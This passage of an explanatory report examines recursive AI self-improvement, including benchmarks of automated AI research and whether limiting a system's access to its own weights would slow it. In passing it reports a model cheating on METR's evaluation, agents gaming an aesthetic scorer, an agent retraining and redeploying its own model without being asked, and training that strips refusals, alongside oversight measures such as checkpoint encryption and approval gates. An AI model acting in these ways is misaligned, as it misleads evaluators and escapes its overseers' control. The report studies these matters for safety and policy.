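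Many of these changes corrected settings that Karpathy had overlooked, such as those of the optimiser. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, cite a comparison where two standard algorithms for tuning settings, CMA-ES and TPE, outperformed autoresearch agents. They conclude that the agents' edits amount to a search over settings. This is a good reason not to credit autoresearch with inventing new methods, though well-chosen settings also benefit a successor.

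Such searches also need a fresh test at the end, because the best score is partly luck, as it was with SELFWRITE. The American company Prime Intellect has run a search of 10,000 trials. Even if none of 10,000 changes had any effect, the best result would be about 3.9 standard deviations above the average. Training again with different random seeds would expose most of these false gains with little extra compute.

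### Whether agents change how models learn

Chi and colleagues designed AI4AI-Bench to test whether agents can improve learning algorithms themselves. They divide the work of improving AI into three levels: systems engineering, data and algorithms. Systems engineering makes training faster, but only up to the limits of the hardware, and work on data depends on a finite stock of human text. In their view, a better algorithm produces more ability from the same compute, and every later training run benefits. They therefore expect most of the compounding in recursive self-improvement to come from algorithms. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, since later runs also benefit from a faster kernel or a better dataset, and algorithmic improvements could run out too.

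The benchmark consists of ten research codebases, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent has four hours on one B300 graphics processor to read the code, change it and try its ideas on a quick approximate test. It submits only the changed code, without any weights it has trained. The benchmark's software then runs this code from the start for up to 12 hours and evaluates the resulting model with a final test that the agent couldn't use. The original code gets the same time and the same test.

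To compare such different tasks, Chi and colleagues convert each result to a common scale. A model that has learned nothing about the task scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1, and the best value the metric allows scores 1. An improvement from the original quality φ_b to φ, with a maximum of φ\*, scores

0.1 + 0.9 × (φ − φ_b) / (φ\* − φ_b)

They tested six models at different levels of reasoning effort, 29 combinations in all. The average score was 0.166, and 124 of the 290 attempts scored below the original algorithm. Claude Opus 5 did best with an average of 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.191. The next table shows six of the tasks.

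| Task | Measure | Original algorithm | Best attempt | Average score of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Share of programming problems solved | 0.127 | 0.138 | 0.09 |
| On-policy distillation | Accuracy in competition mathematics | 0.436 | 0.449 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning over several turns | Share of puzzles solved | 0.170 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Pruning a language model | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.33 |
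| Reinforcement learning for image generation | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.17 |
| Averaging the weights of image models | Accuracy | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.12 |

About 70% of the overall average's margin above 0.1 comes from puzzles and pruning. In supervised fine-tuning, only two of the 29 combinations visibly beat the original algorithm. Agents made almost no progress on supervised fine-tuning or on-policy distillation, which are among the tasks closest to how developers train language models today.

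Some of the large gains are also less useful than they look. The perfect scores on the puzzles came from agents that abandoned reinforcement learning. They generated many puzzles, used a program to find the best move at each step and trained the model to imitate those moves. This was sensible, but it requires a program that can already solve the task. The aesthetic score comes from a model trained on human ratings from 1 to 10, so a score of 17.7 probably reflects images that exploit the scoring model rather than unusually beautiful ones.

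On the other hand, the scale makes some good results look poor, because the top score is often unattainable. In the pruning task, a score of 1 would require a perplexity of 1, which means predicting every token with certainty. The model's published perplexity before pruning was about 10.9, so recovering all of its original quality would score only 0.46. The best attempts reached 0.42.

Chi and colleagues had a language model classify what the agents changed in their submitted code. Of 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 changed only how the training ran, such as how long it lasted or which checkpoint to keep. The other 122 changed what or how the model learned, by altering the objective, the source of feedback, the rule for updating the weights or the data. These 122 scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the other 141. Without the puzzle task, the averages were 0.182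 and 0.128. Stronger models were more likely to change the learning process, which explains part of the gap.

As reasoning effort increased from the lowest level to the highest, the share of submissions that altered the learning process rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues attribute this mainly to a greater willingness to try such changes. But with OpenAI's agent software, the typical number of tests an agent ran in its four hours also rose, from 4 to 16. Twelve of the 19 attempts that produced no usable model came from the two lowest levels, so some of the improvement came from having fewer failed attempts at higher levels.

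### Choosing which experiments to run

Experiments use scarce compute, so a researcher who chooses better ones makes more progress with the same hardware. Good judgment matters most when preparing a large training run, where the effects of a wrong choice may not show up until much later.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests a model's judgment by measuring how often it agrees with experienced AI safety researchers, who compared 92 pairs of research proposals written by Claude. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time at its highest effort, while random guessing would give 50%. A model could be right when it disagrees with the researchers, but the benchmark does not check this by carrying out the proposals.

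Anthropic has also tested how well Claude models choose the next step in real research sessions. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour and showed the models only the work up to that point. A separate Claude model, which knew how the session had turned out, judged the suggestions. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's step to the human's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier. Because these moments were chosen for the researcher's detour, the 64% measures how often the model can improve on a known mistake, not how often it makes better decisions overall. At 127 other moments, where the human had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

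Anthropic's most complete example of automated research is an April 2026 safety project that studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% means the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% means it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. Claude agents, which proposed and tested their own hypotheses and shared their findings, reached 97% after a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute.

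People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which removed much of the difficulty of deciding what to work on. The result didn't transfer cleanly to the models Anthropic uses in production. The agents did very well in the second step of model research, but their method had problems in the third.

### What companies report about their own research

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. Neither number measures how much faster research has become, because code can be longer than necessary or serve projects that nobody would otherwise have undertaken. Anthropic considers the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

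A survey comes a little closer. In March 2026, the median of 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate such gains. Even an accurate fourfold increase in each person's output would not mean that new models arrive four times as fast. If a share p of a project's time goes to work that becomes s times as fast, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

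1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.5 and s = 8, the factor is 1.8. Anthropic has already hit this kind of limit because human code review has become a bottleneck.

Anthropic and OpenAI also test how well their models speed up training code, and their results look very different. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. OpenAI's test, NanoGPT, scores solutions by the fraction of training time they save. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.69%, which makes training 1.1 times as fast, while the best human solution scores 72.38%, or 3.6 times as fast.

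The two companies start from different code, and the size of the speed-up depends largely on how much that code can be improved. Anthropic warns against reading its figure as a speed-up of real training, but the rise from 3 to 52 on the same task shows that the models have become much better at this kind of optimisation.

NanoGPT is one of several tests behind OpenAI's index of self-improvement, the RSI Index, which OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduces.

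| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging of real research experiments | 50.0% | 50.8% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Writing kernels for OpenAI's own chips | 29.3% | 22.4% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | 2.65% | 1.66% | 14.5% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8% | 29.6% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 41.9% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

The index is hard to interpret. Sol's index is 57.9%, but the plain average of its four test scores is 47.3%. Luna scores slightly above GPT-5.5 on the index despite doing worse on three of the four tests. Sol's index also doesn't mean that it can do 57.9% of the work of building a successor. The individual tests are more informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that NanoGPT does not test the ability to design and operate the training of a frontier model. It also reports that in post-training the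 models often settle on a narrow set of strategies.

The results tables on OpenAI's launch page for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, don't include the index, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives it a debugging score of 78.05%. The test consists of 41 real bugs that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix, so Astra solved 32 and Sol 28. Astra's score is still below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability in self-improvement. The company's safety framework defines "High" capability as helping every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would.

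In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern works under supervision on tasks that others choose, which is less demanding than developing a successor alone. OpenAI's models can already do some of this work. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained the smaller Luna model on its own after a fairly vague instruction. Sol needed a way to train Luna, but it didn't need access to its own weights.

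The evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and did not believe it would enable fully automated AI research. METR (2026) based this partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, because its own main measurement had failed. That measurement estimates how long humans take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated so often that discarding those attempts left METR with an estimate of 71 hours and a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

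OpenAI also reports that in the six months before July 2026, the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew a hundredfold, and token use by its internal agents grew about 22-fold. OpenAI acknowledges that these figures do not by themselves measure research progress. The growth may even have left fewer chips for experiments.

Outsiders have little to go on besides the published figures on code, tokens and staff opinion. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described an October 2026 report on the companies' self-improvement work as a rare look at what they are doing. The published figures don't measure acceleration directly. To do that, a company would have to compare similar research projects with and without AI, or track how much compute and calendar time it takes to reach a fixed level of ability.

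### When research uses a current model's internals

Developers often continue training from an existing checkpoint instead of an untrained network, which saves them from repeating the earlier training. This is the most important way in which a current model's weights are used to make the next one. It can work even when the design changes. In 2022, Aran Komatsuzaki and colleagues described sparse upcycling, which copies parts of a trained model several times to form the experts of a larger model and then continues training.

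Only the pipeline has to load the old weights, as with the training methods described earlier. AI4AI-Bench does much the same in its final stage, when the software applies the agent's code to a starting model without the agent present. A company could encrypt its checkpoints and give the key only to the training job. OpenAI already encrypts the checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra and restricts access to them while the model works inside the company as a coding agent.

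Merging combines several trained models into one, usually by averaging their weights:

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₙθₙ

Models must have the same design to be merged, and they normally share a starting point, as when a developer trains several versions of one base model. In AI4AI-Bench's merging task, one agent had 72 versions of an image model to combine. It loaded their weights into a single matrix in the processor's memory and prepared the test images in advance, which cut the time to test a set of coefficients α from about 190 seconds to 0.38 seconds.

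The agent then compared several ways of choosing the coefficients. A plain average reached an accuracy of 0.6880 on the agent's own test. Gradient descent, which requires calculations inside the merged model, reached 0.7020. A greedy search, which adds one model at a time and keeps it only if accuracy improves, reached 0.7025. The greedy search needs only accuracy scores, so a merging service that accepts coefficients and returns an accuracy would have been enough for the best result here. The agent's fast test did require working with the weights in memory, but engineers could build the same test into the service.

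Pruning removes weights from a model so that it takes less compute to run. A typical method scores each weight, for example by multiplying its size by the usual size of the activation it acts on, and sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. The pruning program must read every weight and record activations, but an agent can write and improve the program without looking at the values, because the formula is the same for every weight.

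Closer access can still help an agent find its mistakes. In the pruning task, one agent's first attempt gave a perplexity of 572, far worse than the original method's 53.4. The agent traced the problem to a step that overwrote the first layer's stored input, so that layer was pruned using activations from the last layer. After fixing this, the agent lowered the perplexity to about 13 by changing the pruning rule and then training the remaining weights to imitate the full model. An agent that saw only the perplexity could have found the bug by reading its code, but access to the activations would probably speed up the search.

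Other kinds of compression need even less from the agent. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, and going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter. A fixed program does the rounding, and an agent can use test scores to decide which layers tolerate it. If the compressed model is the one doing the research, the same chips can run more copies of it, which indirectly helps research on the successor. Only the compression program and the servers that run the model need access to the weights.

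The best argument for giving the agent itself access to the weights is that it could help find faults in training, but much of this search can rely on summary numbers. Chi and colleagues describe how machine-learning scientists infer which part of the algorithm is failing from the error over time, the size of the gradients, the randomness of the model's choices and the model's distance from an earlier version. A training job can log all of these without revealing the weights. Other faults are in the software. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time on the cluster and found that a debugging option was responsible. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

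Some faults leave recognisable traces inside the model. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied why a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can start to give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. They compared the model before and after the harmful training using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into recognisable features. One feature, which they linked to morally dubious characters in text, had become much more active, and its activity could predict whether a model would misbehave. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

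An agent doing this kind of work needs activations, or at least a tool that shows which features have changed. If the faulty model is a copy of the agent, this amounts to reading its own internals. The agent doesn't need to edit the weights directly, because it can repair the fault with new training data. In Wang and colleagues' case, the harmful answers were visible in the outputs, so black-box tests could have caught the problem but would have revealed less about its cause. Access to activations matters most when a fault does not yet show up in any test of the outputs and would otherwise pass into the successor.

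## What restrictions on weight access would stop

One possible way to slow recursive self-improvement is to keep an AI system from reading its own weights. The argument that this would work has four premises:

1. A system can improve itself only through changes to its own weights.
2. Finding useful changes requires seeing those weights.
3. Developers can deny the system that sight while it does research.
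4. No substitute gives comparable gains.

If all four are true, a system that cannot read its own weights can improve itself very little. It must also be unable to read its activations, or the weights and activations of any copy, because an identical copy contains the same numbers.

### Whether the weights must be the system's own

Training stores a model's lasting abilities in its weights, so a system that never changes them can only make better use of the abilities it already has. Updating the weights can make a large difference, as Kim and colleagues found when they added weight updates to scaffold search.

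Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the main objection in a short note in July 2015. He pointed out that an AI can improve without modifying itself. The easiest way is to create another agent and give that agent its resources and abilities, but the AI can also stay as it is and improve the process around it. Armstrong concluded that preventing self-modification is "not an effective safety measure". Later summaries credit him with the view that an AI can improve itself without full access to its own code. His note is about modifying code rather than reading it, but the view follows if an AI can build the new agent without reading its own code.

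One reader replied that an AI could not build a strong new agent if it knew neither its own source code nor the basic principles of its design. The principles do matter, but a language model's are in papers, textbooks and training code, not in its weight file. A similar exchange followed Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard*, from September 2015. One commenter suggested keeping AIs from accessing their source code. The answer was that this is possible but adds "another failure point", and that a world able to build one AI would have plenty of tools for building others.

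*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* divides self-improvement into about 30 sublevels, from hardware to learning to the master algorithm, and suggests that the gains from different levels could multiply. If each of 30 levels made a system 1.1 times as capable, the total factor would be 17.4, and blocking one level would reduce it to 15.9. The count of 30 comes from a classification rather than a measurement, and blocking a level that others depend on would reduce the total further. Still, if gains multiply this way, restricting one kind of change would leave most of the improvement in place.

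Other writers hoped to rule out self-improvement by design. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that runs an algorithm its programmers know and does not improve itself. The article warns that people might have to supervise such an agent constantly if it would prefer to think differently. Language models do not fit this description because nobody fully understands the algorithms that training produces.

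Supporters of the restriction can argue from a weaker premise, that large gains require changing some model's weights. This is probably true, since even a successor with a completely new design has to be trained. But that is a reason to limit training in general, rather than to single out the weights of the system doing the research.

### Whether the agent has to see them

Fan and colleagues' repair experiment is the best evidence that finding a useful change can require seeing the weights. The fault was visible in the weights but could not be located from the damaged model's scores.

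Most changes to weights come from training, where an agent can choose the examples and let the optimiser calculate the new weights. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 study by the security company Irregular, shows this happening during ordinary software maintenance. One open-weight model powered both a coding agent and an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language called kelp. The application scored 0% on held-out requests. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to fix the system, without mentioning training. The agent traced the problem to the shared model, fine-tuned it and installed the new version, which then powered both the application and future instances of the agent.

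Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had the weights and training tools, and less often when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models suggested fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code mentioned training, but they completed the full update less reliably. The agent in this experiment could open the weight files, but it could have sent the same examples to a training interface instead.

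One reply is that the training program has access to the weights even if the agent does not. That is true, but developers cannot train the model without giving the training program that access, and useful changes often do not require the agent itself to see the weights. The argument therefore has a false premise whether "seeing" refers only to the agent or also includes the training program.

A more modest claim survives, that seeing the weights and activations makes useful changes cheaper to find and hidden faults easier to catch.

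### Whether a working researcher can do without them

Withholding the weights from only the agent is technically feasible, as OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra's checkpoints show. Work on a successor does not normally require access to the weights.

Companies nevertheless have good reasons to give research agents broad access. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, agents at AI companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's researchers use an unreleased model, called Model 2, to write software and generate training data. Feedbagel's *How Anthropic contains Claude's expanding access across its products* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude now routinely has enough access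 to take down an internal service. The company would have rejected such access "out of hand" a year earlier, but it finds that the access makes its developers more productive.

Anthropic also treats this access as a source of risk. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview analyses the danger that a model with powerful access might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists an incident from the company's August 2026 report in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

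These accounts do not show that agents routinely read weight files. A company can let an agent restart a service or launch a training job without letting it open a checkpoint.

Research on a model's internals is harder to do without access to the weights. An agent that investigates why a model misbehaves may need that model's activations, and the model most in need of study is often the newest, which may also be the best researcher available. The developer could assign the work to an older model, or provide a tool that reports only which internal features have changed. But the older model would probably be less able, and the tool would be useful only for questions its designers had anticipated. Developers can withhold the weights from most research agents and lose little, with interpretability as the main exception.

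### Substitute models

An agent that cannot study itself can develop methods on open-weight models, on its own smaller or older relatives, or on models it trains from scratch. Some open-weight models are nearly as capable as the best closed models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as frontier closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An agent can therefore practise on a model with many of the same abilities, although similar scores do not imply similar internals.

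A company's own models may be closer still. Anthropic describes Model 2 as only somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, so a rule that denied Model 2 access to its own weights would still let it study a model nearly as capable as itself. If the two models came from the same checkpoint, some findings about particular weights in Mythos 5 might also apply to Model 2.

Without a shared checkpoint, such findings usually do not carry over, even between models of identical design. Take a network with one hidden layer, which computes

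f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x)

where φ is a simple function that acts on each hidden unit separately. Let P be a matrix that puts the units in a different order. Reordering the units before or after applying φ gives the same result, so φ(PW₁x) = Pφ(W₁x). Since Pᵀ undoes the reordering,

W₂Pᵀφ(PW₁x) = W₂φ(W₁x)

The reordered network has different weight matrices but gives exactly the same outputs. Three hidden units have six equivalent orders, and n units have n! of them. Training from a different random start can settle on any of these orders, and usually produces somewhat different units too. GPT-6 Astra's edit to column 507 of a matrix in Qwen3.5-0.8B therefore gives no reason to edit column 507 in another model.

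Copies of one trained model keep their units in the same order. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers can fine-tune such copies on different tasks and often add the resulting weight changes together in a single model.

Methods carry over from one model to another more easily than the specific numbers computed for each model. Editors used the formula W − αuuᵀW on models from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, but computed a new direction u for each one. The changes that Karpathy's autoresearch agent found on a small model also helped a larger one.

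Methods can still fail on a new model. The new model may not have the fault that the method repairs, which is probably why weight editing did so little for Gemma 3 270M. A stronger model may also have less room to improve, as with Qwen3.5-9B, which gained far less from GPT-6 Astra's edits than Qwen3.5-0.8B did. The scaffold that AIDE² developed for Gemini 3 Flash made no clear difference to Claude Fable 5 on machine-learning competitions. Anthropic's automated work on supervising stronger models did not transfer cleanly to the company's production models.

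A smaller related model is also a poor substitute for the agent in self-editing experiments. Fan and colleagues found that self-editing helped only the largest of the models they tested, so an agent that experimented on smaller related models could easily conclude that the method does not work.

These failures make substitutes less convenient, because the agent has to repeat promising experiments on larger models. But this problem arises in research on successors anyway, and even an agent with full access to its own weights has to check that methods found on other models carry over. The last premise is strongest for a repair to one particular model, where no other model has the same fault in the same place. Even then, changing the settings may bring most of the gain, as it did for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

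### Restrictions and routes

In the table, each restriction applies to the agent and to any job it starts. "Closed" means the agent can no longer use the route, and "hampered" means it can still use the route but with fewer or worse options. "Writing values" means setting the agent's own weights to numbers that the agent or its program chose, so ordinary training does not count.

| Restriction | Direct editing | Self-training | Distillation | Scaffolding | Successor research |
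|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reading of own weights or activations | Hampered: only blind edits | Open: training job reads them | Open: needs only outputs | Open: files outside the model | Open: new set of weights |
| No writing of values | Closed: no way to make the edit | Open: optimiser sets values | Open: optimiser sets values | Open: weights stay fixed | Open: optimiser sets values |
| No training runs on own checkpoints | Open: involves no training | Closed: nothing to train | Hampered: needs another model as student | Open: weights stay fixed | Hampered: no head start from own weights |
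| No training of any model | Open: involves no training | Closed: nothing to train | Closed: student cannot learn | Open: prompts and code remain | Hampered: only design and code |
| Limits on experimental compute | Hampered: fewer tests of edits | Hampered: fewer, shorter runs | Hampered: less text and training | Hampered: fewer versions tested | Hampered: fewer, smaller comparisons |

A ban on reading the weights affects only direct editing, and it doesn't prevent that, because edits made without reading the weights can still help. Ling and colleagues showed this with a random sampler. Adding a ban on writing weight values prevents direct editing but leaves the other four routes open.

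A ban on all training by agents would stop much more, though agents could still contribute to a successor that people train, such as by speeding up its kernels, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini. Agents would also lose some ways to improve their scaffolds. In SIA, for example, an agent trained a text classifier as part of its scaffold.

Limits on compute affect every route because agents have to test their changes. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of work on recursive self-improvement, cites a study in which testing accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost. In the same study, simple baselines used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens, so a moderate limit might reduce waste before it slowed progress. Compute limits would also have less effect on systems such as ELITE, which search without benchmark tests.

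### Proposed limits on automated research

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists proposed as a red line that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This rule would cover every column of the table, but its effect depends on what people have to approve. SEAL finished about two training runs a minute, too fast for a person to review each one. If people instead approved each model before it replaced the current one, they would make one decision per round.

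Irregular favours controls at this level. It wants organisations to decide whether an agent may change the model, and then to evaluate and approve the new model separately. An agent may have legitimate reasons to train models and deploy software without being authorised to replace the model it runs on.

Even a few decisions can be hard to make well. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* estimates how much research output people would have to supervise and reviews evidence that this is difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology, which has an $875,000 grant to develop controls, also says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring.

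Other proposals address compute. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) asks developers to detect internal agents that misuse computing power, such as by starting unauthorised training runs. Some American politicians want a moratorium on new data centres. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, calls such broad bans poorly reasoned and notes that "pacing" AI development could mean many different policies. Limiting the compute that agents may use for experiments would be much narrower than banning data centres, which would also restrict the services people use.

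Existing law leaves most of these choices to the developer. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI require developers to plan for the risks of using their models internally. These rules matter for self-improvement because a model can work on research before its release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. This covers edits an agent makes without approval, but the developer can still authorise such edits. AISI is working on shared practices for developers, but says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it will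 not impose requirements itself.

Anthropic has tried restricting how a model is used. Willison quotes its description of safeguards that make Claude Fable 5 less effective at some AI development work without telling the user. The methods include changing prompts and adding steering vectors, and Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic. They limit the help customers can get from Claude Fable 5, regardless of what access those customers have to other models' weights.

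### Protection against theft and tampering

Developers have strong reasons to protect weights even if doing so hardly slows research. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists theft by outsiders, misuse by insiders, and harmful actions by the model itself as ways an advanced model can do harm before its release. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of the whole training run and can use the model without the developer's monitoring, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

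Control over changes to the weights also matters. Irregular showed that an agent can remove a model's learned refusals by training it, and that a retrained model can learn sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model.

Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes ASL-3, the security standard Anthropic adopted in May 2025, which includes protection against weight theft. One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At ten megabytes a second, for example, copying out a terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours. A summary with 100 four-byte numbers for each of a model's 320 tensors is 128 kilobytes and would take about a hundredth of a second. A developer can therefore make theft much harder while still giving a research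 agent useful facts about the weights.

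## How much slower improvement would run

Even if agents could not read or edit weights, most ways of improving a model would still be available, though some might be slower. The length of the delay depends on whether weight access gives a one-time gain or speeds up all later progress.

### One-off gains and changes of pace

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. When A triples, developers can train an equally capable model with a third of the compute. If A grows by a factor G every year, a single gain by a factor m saves

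ln m / ln G years

Suppose direct editing gave a one-time 1.3-fold increase in training efficiency, which otherwise triples every year. The increase would save ln 1.3 / ln 3 = 0.262 / 1.099 ≈ 0.24 years, or about three months. A developer without it would stay about three months behind one that had it.

The threefold figure is a 2024 estimate for pretraining, in which a model learns from general text. For the whole process of building a model, Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2025 estimate of 3.5-fold and a 2026 estimate of tenfold by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. Other estimates fall outside this range. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only 1.6-fold growth when data and model size stay fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how quickly later models reduce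 the compute needed to match an earlier level of ability.

| Estimate of software progress | Growth per year | Time saved by one 1.3-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 6.7 months |
| 2024 estimate, pretraining | 3-fold | 2.9 months |
| 2025 estimate, whole process | 3.5-fold | 2.5 months |
| Ho, whole process, 2026 | 10-fold | 1.4 months |
| MIRI, catching up with earlier models | 60-fold | 0.8 months |

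With Ho's more recent estimate, the same gain is worth about six weeks.

A recurring gain has a much larger effect. If threefold annual growth includes a new 1.3-fold gain from weight access each year, losing that access cuts growth to 3/1.3 ≈ 2.3-fold a year. Every milestone then takes 31% longer to reach, so later milestones are delayed more.

A general equation for progress is

dA/dt = k·f(A)

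Here k sets the overall pace, and f(A) describes how progress depends on the level already reached. It may rise because better AI speeds up research, or fall because good ideas become harder to find. Getting from A₀ to A₁ takes

T = (1/k) ∫ dA / f(A), with A running from A₀ to A₁

If a restriction multiplies the rate by 1 − s at every level, k becomes (1 − s)k and the integral stays the same, so the time rises from T to T/(1 − s). That is 11% longer for s = 0.1 and twice as long for s = 0.5. These values of s are illustrations, because nobody has measured it.

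The result holds for any f, including one that makes progress accelerate. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, find the same in their simulations, where doubling the initial speed makes the whole process run twice as fast.

The delay is smaller if something outside the loop, such as the supply of chips, is also growing. Suppose k doubles every year and a milestone is two years away. Halving the pace then delays the milestone to 2.8 years from now rather than four, because the extra time also brings extra chips.

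A constant s cannot change whether progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if research productivity rose by at least 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, probably an overestimate, over a period in which Claude models rose by 16 points, or 9% per point. Cutting productivity by the same fraction at the start and end of the period would leave the 9% unchanged.

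If s grows with ability, however, the restriction weakens the feedback itself. Suppose reading weights was useless at the start of the 16 points but doubled research productivity by the end. Without access, the fourfold gain would be only twofold, or 4.4% per point. Experiments on today's models could therefore understate the long-run effect of a restriction.

### The time it takes to retrain

The strongest reason to expect direct editing to speed up improvement substantially is that training takes time. Epoch AI uses three months as the typical length of a new training run. If an agent could instead write each improvement directly into the weights, the next round of research could start much sooner.

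Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines how much training slows an accelerating loop. Davidson considers a period after AI has taken over all AI research, when software keeps improving while the number of chips stays fixed. He uses a standard economic growth model, which his later report with Houlden writes out as

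dS/dt = a·R^λ·S^(1−β), where R = L^α·C^(1−α)

S is the level of software, L is AI labour, C is the compute for experiments and a is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for diminishing returns when many researchers work at once, β accounts for improvements becoming harder to find, and α is the importance of labour relative to compute. L grows in proportion to S because better software provides more AI labour. With C fixed, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(αλ−β), so progress accelerates if αλ > β.

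Davidson describes the acceleration by N, the number of times software must double before doublings come twice as fast. Each doubling then takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the one before. His central estimate is N = 5. If the first doubling takes a month, the next takes 0.87 months and the one after that 0.76 months. Under Davidson's model, software would become infinitely good after 7.7 months, but in reality some limit would end the process sooner.

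Developers can use better algorithms to shorten training, which would become a bottleneck if it still took three months while research sped up. A twofold gain in efficiency lets them train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time on the same chips. To double the overall pace, they need five doublings of software to double the speed of research and one more to halve the training time. This raises N from 5 to 6, and the series adds up to 9.2 months, about 20% longer. Retraining causes a larger proportional delay if acceleration would otherwise be extreme. With N = 1, it raises N to 2 and makes the process 71% longer.

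Davidson and Houlden's later report implies an even smaller delay. Its central values are αλ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, which give N = 20 at the start. In the same calculation, raising N to 21 lengthens the time by only about 5%.

Davidson also ran a simulation in which AI takes over research suddenly. At that point, software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025, but the model in use has just finished a 100-day training run. In the version with retraining, compute is split evenly between research and further training. In the version without it, all the compute goes to research, and every improvement takes effect immediately.

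| N | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, first run 100 days | Months with retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not reported |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

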